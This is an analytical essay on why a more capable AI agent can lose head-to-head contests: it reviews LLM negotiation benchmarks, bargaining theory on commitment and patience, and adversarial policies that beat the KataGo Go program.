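In the cooperative game with one issue, GPT-4 had the highest agreed-only payoff but the lowest total payoff. It got 87% of the maximum when it reached a deal, but it reached one in only 50% of its negotiations. GPT-3.5 got 80% and reached a deal in 65%. With two issues, GPT-4 again had the highest agreed-only payoff but tied for the lowest total payoff, and it reached a deal in 33% of its negotiations, compared with 43% for GPT-3.5.

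GPT-3.5's rank also depends on the number of issues. In competitive games, it had the highest total payoff with one issue but fell to fourth with two, behind GPT-4. When only completed deals are counted, its payoff was the highest with one issue and tied for highest with two, so most of the drop doesn't show up in that measure.

Davidson and colleagues call GPT-3.5 the strongest negotiator overall, "leading almost every category". It led or tied in six of twelve categories, if agreement rate, total payoff and agreed-only payoff are counted separately for each of the four kinds of game. Many of the differences are also small. In the cooperative game with one issue, for example, GPT-4 beat the next-best model on agreed-only payoff and trailed GPT-3.5 on total payoff, each by about 1.4 standard errors.

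GPT-4 had the same strength in self-play. When two copies negotiated the length of a lease, they got 99% of the maximum in the deals they made, so almost every deal was for the full 36 months that both sides wanted. GPT-3.5's copies got 78%, equivalent to a lease of about 29 months. But GPT-4's agreement rate fell as the games became more complex, from 75% with one distributive issue to 35% with two and 5% with two that the copies weighted differently. Across all self-play games, GPT-4's copies used an average of 9.6 of the ten rounds, compared with 6.3 for GPT-3.5's.

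The cooperative games also show how a head-to-head comparison can undervalue an agent. It measures only which side did better, so GPT-4 gets no credit for finding terms that suited both. In cooperative deals between the two, GPT-3.5 got 75% of its maximum and GPT-4 got 69%. GPT-4 "lost" by a margin well within the error, but it did far better than the 43% it got from GPT-3.5 in competitive games. GPT-3.5 also did better than in its deals with the other three models, where it got only 63% or 64%. On average, agents got more from cooperative deals with GPT-4 than from deals with any other opponent.

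### Applying the definitions to the results

Dominance, monotonicity and transitivity concern the probability of winning, but the head-to-head results are average shares of the points, which can differ widely from it. GPT-3.5 could have averaged 57% over ten deals without losing any, by taking 6 of the 10 points in seven deals and 5 in the other three. It could also have averaged 57% while losing six of the ten deals, by taking 4 points in each of those and 8 or 9 in the other four. An evaluator who used 0.57 as the win probability in the Elo formula could therefore be badly wrong.

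GPT-4 did not strictly dominate GPT-3.5. It averaged 43% of the points, so it must have received less than half in at least one deal and therefore lost at least one match.

Monotonicity requires GPT-4's expected share against every opponent to be at least as large as GPT-3.5's. The main evidence against this comes from games with Command, from which GPT-3.5 took 19 percentage points more than GPT-4 did, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors. GPT-4's 43% share in its direct matches with GPT-3.5 is weaker evidence. Together, these results make it plausible that monotonicity failed in these games, but a repeat experiment is needed to confirm it because the main evidence comes from one opponent, picked out after seeing the results.

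The soft-agreement results also appear to violate strong transitivity. GPT-3.5 took 68% from Command, and Command took 54% from Chat-Bison. Strong transitivity therefore requires GPT-3.5 to take at least 68% from Chat-Bison, but the two tied at 50%. The tie also falls short of weak transitivity, which requires more than 50%, but it is little evidence against the weak form because the figures are rounded.

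The evidence for this violation is weaker than the size of the shortfall suggests. The 18-point difference between GPT-3.5's results against the two opponents is about 1.9 standard errors. The difference is also a violation only if Command is really better than Chat-Bison, and Command's lead is just 0.8 standard errors. If Chat-Bison were slightly better, we would expect GPT-3.5 to do at least as well against Command as against Chat-Bison, which it did.

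The soft-agreement table has no cycles. It scores 1 for partial grading and 0.5 for strict total grading, two measures that Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo proposed. The second score is lower because GPT-3.5 tied with Chat-Bison and Claude 2, which leaves half the trios of models without a strict order.

The hard-agreement table contains an apparent cycle. Chat-Bison scored 53% against Command, Command scored 54% against Claude 2, and Claude 2 scored 54% against Chat-Bison. Chat-Bison's lead is 0.2 standard errors and Command's is 0.8. Claude 2's lead has no standard error, probably because only one group of negotiations produced any deals. The three pairings reached hard agreements in 6%, 15% and 10% of their competitive negotiations. In 25 negotiations, those rates would produce between one and four deals per pairing, so a single different deal could reverse or remove the cycle.

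Three more trios in the same table form cycles:

- Chat-Bison beat GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, and GPT-4 beat Chat-Bison.
- Claude 2 beat GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, and GPT-4 beat Claude 2.
- Command beat Claude 2, Claude 2 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat Command.

Four of the ten trios form cycles, and each cycle includes at least one lead of less than one standard error. If a coin flip decided each of the ten pairings, four or more cycles would appear about 30% of the time. The study therefore gives no good evidence of a cycle.

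### Other explanations for GPT-4's results

Even if GPT-4 did take less than GPT-3.5, the cause may be how the researchers set up and scored the games. Small samples are the most obvious problem. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reached soft agreements in 44% of their competitive negotiations, so 15 runs of a game would yield only six or seven deals. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to run enough negotiations to narrow the errors further.

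Leaving out failed negotiations is a less likely explanation for this particular result. Both agents score zero when a negotiation fails, so including failures lowers both averages by the same proportion. With an agreement rate of 44%, GPT-3.5's average falls from 57% to about 25% and GPT-4's falls from 43% to about 19%, so GPT-3.5 stays ahead by a smaller margin. Leaving out failures matters more in the averages across opponents, because each model has a different agreement rate.

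GPT-4 might have been at a disadvantage because it followed the 64-word limit more closely than the other models. In self-play, GPT-4 kept every note and message within the limit. GPT-3.5 did so for 74% of its notes and 78% of its messages, and Claude 2 for less than 10% of either. If longer messages are more persuasive, the models that exceeded the limit had an advantage.

But the models behaved more alike when they played each other. GPT-4 kept 81% of its messages within the limit and GPT-3.5 kept 72%, so the limit can explain little of the result between them. In preliminary tests, raising the limit from 64 to 128 words made almost no difference to how often agents agreed, though it may still have affected how they divided the points. Davidson and colleagues later thought that the limit should have risen with the number of issues, but they did not test this rigorously.

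The choice of settings may have favoured GPT-3.5, because the researchers used it for most of the experiments in which they chose the word limit, the conversation format and how much of their own earlier notes the agents could see. They ran smaller checks on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Chat-Bison to avoid fitting the settings to one model. They gave every model the same prompts, and acknowledge that other prompts would probably have suited each model better. However, telling an agent that it was an expert negotiator, or an awful one, changed its average payoff by no more than the margin of error.

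At least one setting was chosen to accommodate GPT-4. The prompt showed the current round and how many remained, because in early tests GPT-4 often failed to close a deal without this information. It would quickly get close, for example with one side at $900 and the other at $1,000, and then move in ever smaller steps to $925 and $942, which were not permitted rents. Davidson and colleagues point out that continuing to haggle is sensible when nobody knows when the negotiation will end.

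Showing the round number raised GPT-4's agreement rate by almost 50% but had little effect on GPT-3.5. All the main results come from negotiations that showed the number, although the researchers had hesitated to include it because agents that know which round is last can reason backwards from it. In that round, any payoff above zero is better than no deal, so whoever makes the final offer can demand nearly everything. Hiding the number would probably have lowered GPT-4's total payoff because it would have reached fewer deals, which has little to do with its skill at getting good terms.

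The same kind of sensitivity appears in a much newer model. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a GPT-5.1 chat model negotiate a job offer under a time limit. When the agents knew only the total time allowed, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When they also saw the remaining time on every turn, they reached a deal in 97 of 300, although their offers were worth about the same. With a limit on turns instead of seconds, they reached a deal at least 98% of the time. A low agreement rate can therefore reflect what the prompt tells a model about the deadline more than the model's ability to negotiate.

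GPT-4 came out ahead in other negotiation tests from the same period. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024) tested individual negotiating skills, such as working out what the other side wants, and found GPT-4 ahead of the other models. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, a benchmark in which several agents negotiate over several issues, GPT-3.5 mostly failed, while GPT-4 did better but still had trouble reaching agreement in the harder games. A recent attempt to reproduce that benchmark, *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), found that a model's performance varied inconsistently from one game to another, and questioned whether any single negotiation game is a valid test of capability. GPT-4's poor results over rent may therefore be specific to the games the researchers used and how they scored them.

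All five models are long obsolete. GPT-4 already had a stronger successor when the preprint appeared. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) rated GPT-4 Turbo 64 points above the June version of GPT-4. Newer experiments are also much larger. *PieArena* (2026) includes more than 25,000 negotiations between language-model agents, over eight times as many as Davidson and colleagues published.

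## Why capability is not the same as bargaining power

Even if GPT-3.5 did take more than GPT-4 in their rent negotiations, it was not necessarily the better negotiator. How two sides divide a gain also depends on which can stick to a position, which loses less by waiting, and how willing each is to risk ending with nothing. Economists worked out much of this between the 1950s and the 1980s, with people, firms and governments in mind.

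In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) distinguished between efficiency, in which the two sides look for changes that benefit both, such as a longer lease, and distribution, in which they haggle over something like the rent. Skill helps with efficiency, as it did when copies of GPT-4 negotiated leases. But Schelling argued that in distribution, intelligence and skill in debate are "by no means universal advantages" and often hurt the side that has them.

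### Commitment

Suppose that any price within some range is better for both sides than no deal. At any price in that range, at least one side would accept something worse, and the other knows it, so the range gives them no reason to settle on one price over another. Talks end when one side makes the last concession because it expects that the other won't. A bargainer can therefore gain by becoming unable to concede, as long as the other side knows about it.

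In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller may not believe a claim that $16,000 is the limit, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if the price is any higher. Paying $17,000 would then leave the buyer $2,000 worse off instead of $3,000 better off. Because the buyer would walk away from any price above $16,000, the seller can only take that price or lose the sale. Any forfeit over $4,000 would work, because that is the most the buyer could gain by going above the limit.

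A bet that the seller can see and nobody can cancel is all the buyer needs, even without any skill at arguing. The seller might still get around the bet by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party would have reason to accept because it collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000.

Other commitments rely on what usually counts as weakness. A purchasing agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months is in a stronger position than one who is free to use judgement. A government whose legislature has fixed its terms by law can hold to them more easily than one that may negotiate as it likes. Schelling also observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. A threat of mutual harm has no effect on an opponent who cannot understand it.

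A language-model agent with a fixed limit in its prompt resembles the purchasing agent. If a landlord's agent cannot go below $1,300 and the tenant's agent will accept any deal that gives it points, they will settle at $1,300, and the landlord gets 8 points to the tenant's 2. The landlord's agent could be a much weaker model than the tenant's. But the tenant's agent normally cannot see the other side's prompt, so it has to infer from the conversation that the limit is real.

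Commitment works in bargaining because both sides lose if they fail to agree. In two-player poker and other zero-sum games, neither player can threaten a shared loss. When a stronger agent loses one of these games, it is usually because the opponent's strategy works well against that agent's particular habits.

### Patience and fear of failure

Delay can also hurt one side more than the other. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two players who take turns proposing how to divide something worth 1. If the responder refuses, the roles switch in the next round. Each player has a discount factor, d₁ or d₂, which is the value today of receiving 1 a round later. A player with a factor of 0.90 loses 10% of the value with each round of delay.

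Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share that player 2 keeps when it does. Player 1 has to offer just enough that player 2 would not rather refuse and make its own offer next round. That alternative is worth d₂y to player 2 today, so 1 − x = d₂y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d₁x. Combining the two equations gives the share of a player 1 who moves first:

$$x = \frac{1 - d_2}{1 - d_1 d_2}$$

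If d₁ is 0.90 and d₂ is 0.95, then player 1's share, x, is 0.05/0.145, or about 0.34, even though player 1 makes the first offer and reasons perfectly. If player 1 were as patient as player 2, its share would be 0.51. Moving first matters much less than patience here, because player 1 with d₁ at 0.90 would still get 0.31 if it moved second.

Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount for each round of delay. A small difference between their losses then decides almost the entire split. If player 1 loses 2% of the total per round and player 2 loses only 1%, player 1 gets 1% of the total even when it moves first. If the losses are swapped, player 1 gets all of it.

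Real bargainers do not follow Rubinstein's model exactly. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* tested players with unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the results. To fit the data, a model had to include a tendency to refuse unequal offers, which would protect an impatient player from the worst deals.

Patience probably does not explain GPT-4's poor results over rent. In the games that Davidson and colleagues ran, points kept their value from round to round, so agents lost nothing by delaying as long as they agreed within the ten rounds. GPT-4 also seems to have been the more patient of the two models, since its copies bargained for longer in self-play. In a game that penalises delay, an evaluator who wants to compare skill should give both agents the same discount factor or swap the factors between matches.

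Fear of failure works in a similar way. John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers reach the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) applies this rule to a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides have to agree on a tariff t between 0 and 1, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. If the country's payoff is t and the Union's is 1 − t, the product is greatest at a tariff of 1/2.

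Now suppose the country is risk-averse, so it prefers a guaranteed moderate tariff to a gamble between a high tariff and failure. Kıbrıs represents this by making the country's payoff the square root of t. The product √t(1 − t) is greatest at t = 1/3, so the country gets a lower tariff even though it is no worse at negotiating. Under Nash's rule, a bargainer always benefits when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. If bargainers report their own attitudes to risk, each therefore does best by appearing less cautious than it is.

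Kıbrıs reports that Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved in 1986 that the outcome of Rubinstein's alternating-offers game approaches Nash's solution as both players become very patient.

### How more possibilities can mean a smaller payoff

In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky criticised Nash's rule because it can leave a bargainer worse off when better deals become possible. They required that if the set of possible agreements grows, and the most that player 1 could hope for stays the same, player 2 must not end up worse off. Kıbrıs calls this property individual monotonicity. It differs from probabilistic monotonicity, which concerns an agent's chance of winning.

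Two sets of possible payoffs prove that Nash's rule violates it. In each pair, player 1's payoff comes first, and the players get (0, 0) if they fail to agree.

- The smaller set has corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (3/4, 3/4) and (1, 0).
- The larger set has corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0).

The larger set contains the smaller one. The best possible payoff for each player is still 1, but for every payoff above zero that player 1 might receive, the most player 2 can get has risen. For example, when player 1 gets 0.75, player 2 could get at most 0.75 before and can now get up to 0.775.

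In the smaller set, the product of the payoffs is greatest at (3/4, 3/4), where it is about 0.56. In the larger set, the best agreements lie on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). If player 1 gets u, player 2 gets 1 − 0.3u, and the product is u − 0.3u². The product increases until u = 1, so Nash's rule gives (1, 0.7), where the product is 0.70. Player 2's payoff has fallen from 0.75 to 0.70, although its possibilities have expanded.

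This happens because player 2 now loses less by conceding. In the smaller set, raising player 1's payoff above 3/4 means player 2 loses three points for every point player 1 gains. In the larger set player 2 loses only 0.3, so a rule that maximises the product of the two payoffs raises player 1's payoff at player 2's expense.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule keeps the players' gains in proportion to the most each could get. Here that means equal payoffs, which rise from 0.75 to about 0.77 when the set expands, so player 2 gains. But their rule violates one of Nash's conditions, that removing agreements the players would not have chosen should not change the outcome. Each rule is the only one that satisfies its own list of conditions, so no rule can satisfy both lists.

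All of this concerns the deals available to the players, not their skill. It shows that we cannot assume an agent will get more just because better deals are available to it, even if its own skill at finding trades created them. It does not show that a more capable agent will get less.

### Losing matches while earning more

A simple example brings commitment and capability together. Three kinds of agent divide 100 points and get nothing if they fail to agree:

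- A hardliner demands 70 and refuses anything less.
- A maximiser accepts any gain, because something is better than nothing.
- A fair player refuses less than 50.

Maximisers and fair players split the points evenly with each other and with their own kind. A hardliner deadlocks with another hardliner or with a fair player. The table shows what the agent in each row earns against each opponent, and its average in two pools.

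| | Maximiser | Hardliner | Fair player | Each type met equally often | 80% maximisers, 10% hardliners, 10% fair players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximiser** | 50 | 30 | 50 | 43 | 48 |
| **Hardliner** | 70 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 56 |
| **Fair player** | 50 | 0 | 50 | 33 | 45 |

The maximiser loses every match against a hardliner by 30 to 70, but accepting is still the right choice because refusing would earn it nothing. When agents meet each type equally often, the maximiser has the highest average score and the hardliner the lowest, even though the hardliner never loses a match. An evaluator who counted wins instead of points would therefore rank the hardliner first.

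When most agents in the pool are maximisers, the hardliner also comes first on points. The agents behave as before, but in 80% of its matches the hardliner now faces one that will give way. If the rest of the pool is split evenly between hardliners and fair players, the hardliner takes the lead once maximisers make up more than two-thirds of the pool. This matters for language models because developers who train them to be agreeable may be filling the pool with agents that give way.

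The example contains a reversal if the maximiser is the more capable agent, and it is reasonable to call it that because it makes the best of whatever terms it faces. There is no cycle, because only matches between the hardliner and the maximiser have a winner. The even split between two maximisers is an assumption. Each would accept less than 50, so a maximiser that could commit to demanding 70 would do better against the other.

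The political scientist Robert Axelrod found that an agent can earn the most points in a tournament without outscoring its opponent in any match. In 1980, he published the results of a tournament in which programs submitted by game theorists played the prisoner's dilemma for 200 rounds per match. Each player got 3 points in a round if both cooperated and 1 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, it got 5 and the other got 0. The winner was tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It also won a second tournament with 62 entries, whose designers knew the results of the first.

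Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent. It betrays only in response to a betrayal, so it never exploits its opponent more often than its opponent exploits it, and it ends each match either tied or 5 points behind. Against a program that always betrays, it gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 199, and loses by 199 to 204. But two copies of tit-for-tat playing each other earn 600 points each, while two copies of the program that always betrays earn only 200 each. If each program plays one match against its own copy and one against the other program, tit-for-tat averages 399.5 points and the program that always betrays averages 202.

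Tit-for-tat's success also depended on which other programs were in the tournament. Axelrod worked out that a more forgiving program, which betrays only after two betrayals in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second tournament, where it finished 24th.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Neither the hardliner nor tit-for-tat needs to understand its opponent. More capable language models might gain an advantage by working out what the other side values and using that to bargain. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that have this knowledge benefit from it.

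The researchers had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model released in 2025, negotiate the sale of a car. The copies had to settle ten terms, including the price, model, colour, delivery time and warranty. Each copy had its own randomly drawn weights for how much each term mattered. Payoffs were scaled so that 0 was a copy's walk-away point and 1 was its ideal contract. The buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with 100 negotiations in each of these four conditions.

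| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's payoff rose by 0.069, about 3.3 standard errors, and the seller's fell by 0.044, about 1.7 standard errors. The fall may be due to chance, but a substantial gain for the seller is very unlikely. A buyer who had the list gained only 0.016, which is well within the margin of error.

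These payoffs are averages over completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the buyer's gain from an informed seller disappears (0.57 before and 0.56 after), and the seller's average drops from 0.39 to 0.31. The failure rate is noisy, though. In a separate set of 100 negotiations in which neither side had the list, 5% failed, compared with 13% in the table. Either way, there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

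The agents did take in the information. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract Qwen's beliefs about the other side from the private reasoning it produced before each offer. They counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the direction that side preferred. Accuracy among informed agents passed roughly 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, though it rose more slowly for sellers than for buyers. Since these agents had the list in their prompts, this mainly shows that they used it in their reasoning. Agents without the list also did better than chance, which is better evidence that they can infer preferences from conversation.

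Sellers tended to offer what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to hold back what they believed the seller wanted. When agents made a concession, they usually gained little or nothing on their own priorities in the same offer. When the two sides preferred different options on features such as the model or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the car model or interior did not get a higher price in return. The average price in those deals was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave way.

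In the 123 deals for a sedan, the final price followed the first price mentioned much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price. An agent that happens to open with a favourable number may therefore do better than one that understands its opponent.

Cosentino and colleagues then had both agents fill in a plan before every offer, naming something to give up and something to demand in return. Among informed agents, the seller's payoff rose from 0.440 to 0.463, the buyer's fell from 0.725 to 0.696, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, but all three changes could be due to chance. The deals also came no closer to efficient contracts, where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a higher trade-in value, and the seller replied by offering accessories for another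 cut to the trade-in value. Each proposal was reasonable on its own, but the exchange made no progress.

The prompts may have contributed to these results. Every agent was told that "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal above its walk-away point was better than none. An agent that follows these instructions, like the maximiser in the three-agent example, has trouble threatening to leave. But agents were also told not to give things away for nothing, and informed agents were told to offer the other side just enough to accept, and the sellers managed neither.

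Cosentino and colleagues hold that an agent using its information strategically should push its partner down to the least the partner would accept, which is a very high standard. Even a perfect reasoner could not do that with information alone. It would also have to convince its partner that it would refuse anything else, which is Schelling's problem of commitment. The sellers' unrewarded concessions are better evidence of poor bargaining, because a seller can avoid them without having to convince its partner of this.

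When both sides were informed, their combined payoff rose from 1.096 to 1.148 and their deals were closer to the efficient set. The agents could use the information to find better deals for the pair, but not to get more for themselves.

DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model from 2025, behaved similarly. Informing only the seller raised the buyer's payoff by 0.070, lowered the seller's by 0.016, and barely changed how often they reached a deal. DeepSeek's buyers were accommodating, while Qwen's held back. In these two models, which are now well behind the best, understanding the opponent, one part of capability, did not bring bargaining power. Both experiments used self-play, so they cannot show a stronger model losing to a weaker one.

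### When a capable agent can commit

One could object that the maximiser in the three-agent example is not really capable, because a capable agent would see the value of commitment and commit too. An agent that could recognise each opponent and adapt would score higher than any of the three, both against equal numbers of each type and in the pool made up mostly of maximisers. It would hold out for 70 against maximisers, split evenly with fair players and accept 30 from hardliners, averaging 50 points in the first case and 64 in the second.

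A more capable agent would still lose to every hardliner by 30 to 70. The hardliner has already committed to demanding 70 points, so the agent can avoid losing only by refusing the deal and drawing 0 to 0, which means giving up 30 points. It should accept the deal if it was told to maximise its points, and refuse if it was told never to finish behind its opponent. Greater capability therefore raises the agent's average score but does not let it win this match.

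To take 70 from the maximisers, the agent also needs a way to commit to that demand. In many negotiation games, either side can announce a final offer and then make another one without penalty. Making offers binding does not solve this, because an agent must then honour its price if the other side accepts, but it can still accept a worse price later. An offer made in a last round that both sides know about is final, but the rules determine who makes it, regardless of skill.

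The other side also has to believe the commitment. People and governments often stake their reputations on a position, and Schelling noted that this works only if others can see both the original position and the final deal. An agent has no reputation to lose if its opponents know nothing of its past matches. But if it plays a long series against opponents who remember its behavior, it can benefit from walking away from an early deal, because this shows that it means what it says.

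A demand is also easier to defend if it rests on a principle. Schelling doubted that anyone could convincingly commit to a wage of exactly $2.07½, since $2.02¼ would seem just as reasonable. A negotiator can more easily defend a round number or a rule such as profit-sharing. By that reasoning, the fair player's demand for an equal split should be more believable than a demand for 70.

Capability can help a negotiator escape someone else's commitment. Schelling described how one side may argue that the other's commitment does not apply, or offer the other side an excuse to back down without losing face. A capable language model might do this well against an opponent that can be swayed by arguments, but it would fail against a program that repeats the same demand regardless of the reply.

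Even when both sides can make binding commitments, capability does not guarantee a good result. If each side knows the other's limits and can announce an irrevocable demand, the first to announce one wins, and speed may have little to do with intelligence. If they have to commit by letter, as in another of Schelling's examples, each may sign a demand before the other's arrives. Two equally capable agents can then commit to incompatible demands and both get nothing.

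## Opponent-specific strategies and exploitable strong agents

A stronger agent can lose even in zero-sum games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where bargaining power plays no part. This is especially likely if its opponent was trained specifically to beat it. The best-documented case is in Go, where two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones.

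### A Go program that beats KataGo and loses to novices

In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs called adversaries to beat it. Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. The adversaries instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. When they looked ahead, they used KataGo's neural network to predict its replies.

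The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning that KataGo picked its moves without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a second adversary with a different method. It leads KataGo to build a group of stones that loops around and connects to itself, then slowly surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often changes its estimate only one move before the capture. The second adversary also beat the unpatched KataGo:

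| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but no practical amount removes the weakness. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

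The second adversary is poor at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals and would easily beat a novice, and a novice beats the adversary. Wang and colleagues were looking for such a cycle, because a program that beat KataGo and everyone else would just be a better Go player.

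Monotonicity also fails across versions of KataGo, which got worse against one adversary as it got better at Go. When KataGo played without search, this adversary beat its strongest version but did much worse against a version from early in its training. A Go expert who studied the games suspected that the early version didn't see the trap either. It played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save it.

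The trained adversary rarely beats other strong programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though even the best humans would win less often. The flaw it exploits is more widespread than these results suggest. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero. The same researcher, playing without computer assistance, also won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

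### What later defences achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developer had a small share of its training games begin from positions where the looping attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

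Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training from attack positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training from attack positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
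| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games used a new attack that leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The other three used variants of the loop. Humans would find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one did not carry over to another.

In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the latest KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to attacks it had trained against, but it remained vulnerable to new ones. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move and 4% when it searched 4,096.

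KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which builds up its judgement from local patterns, could not assess large loops. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program that used a transformer instead, and it was vulnerable too. They think the more likely cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

They also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes relatively little computing power. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. The attacker's advantage comes from being able to adapt after the defender has stopped training.

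An adversary like these needs a frozen copy of its opponent, unrestricted access to that opponent's predictions and a lot of training. Ordinary tournaments between language models have no such agents. The Go results show that a very strong agent can have a serious hidden weakness, but they provide little evidence about how often one language model will find another's by chance.

### Safe play and exploitation

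Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability, which is how much more an opponent that knows an agent's strategy could gain on average than it would if both sides played perfectly. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero because it guarantees at least the average result of perfect play by both sides, whatever the opponent does.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, which averages 0 against everyone. If an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, a player who always chooses paper averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per round. But that player would lose every round to an opponent who always chose scissors.

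| Strategy | Average against the rock-heavy opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

In a zero-sum game where the players swap seats, no opponent can beat an equilibrium strategy on average, so a reversal requires the stronger agent to be exploitable. Monotonicity can fail even when the stronger agent plays perfectly, because a cruder agent may win more against a particular weak opponent. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, since equilibrium play breaks even on average against every opponent. In poker, equilibrium play profits from an opponent's outright blunders, but usually less than a strategy designed to exploit them.

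Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in small games. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so a trained adversary gives only a lower bound. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and perfect play as 0, the adversary's 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability when searching 4,096 positions per move was at least about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

### How language models play unfamiliar betting games

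In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) measured both safe play and exploitation in language models. They wrote a program that generates two-player zero-sum betting games with hidden cards, so that models could not have memorised the solutions. They chose 50 varied games from 2,000 that passed their checks for balance and playability, and ran 40,412 matches among 12 models. Each match was a single deal, which the models replayed with the seats swapped. The models had no memory of earlier deals, did not know who their opponent was, and were told to maximise their expected chips.

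The ratings are in chips per game and predict one model's average lead over another. A lead is one side's gain minus the other's, so a model that wins 3 chips from its opponent has a lead of 6. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first at +0.72, though its margin over the next three models was well within the error. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, came last at −2.56. On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models widened from 3.3 chips to 5.6.

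This ranking described the results well. The higher-rated model led on average in 41 of the 47 pairs that played each other, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. One exception is part of an apparent cycle in which Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-5.4 by 0.44 chips, GPT-5.4 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.45, and Sonnet led Fable by 0.08. On ten newly generated games, the ratings the researchers had predicted in advance had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results.

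The order agreed less closely with an outside capability measure, LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), with a rank correlation of 0.75. Among these models, Fable ranked first on LMArena but joint fifth in the betting games, while Astra ranked fifth on LMArena and first in the games.

Shadarevian and colleagues also solved 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five leading models roughly broke even, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. In the games where the researchers could score every decision, Astra chose an optimal move against equilibrium play 99.1% of the time.

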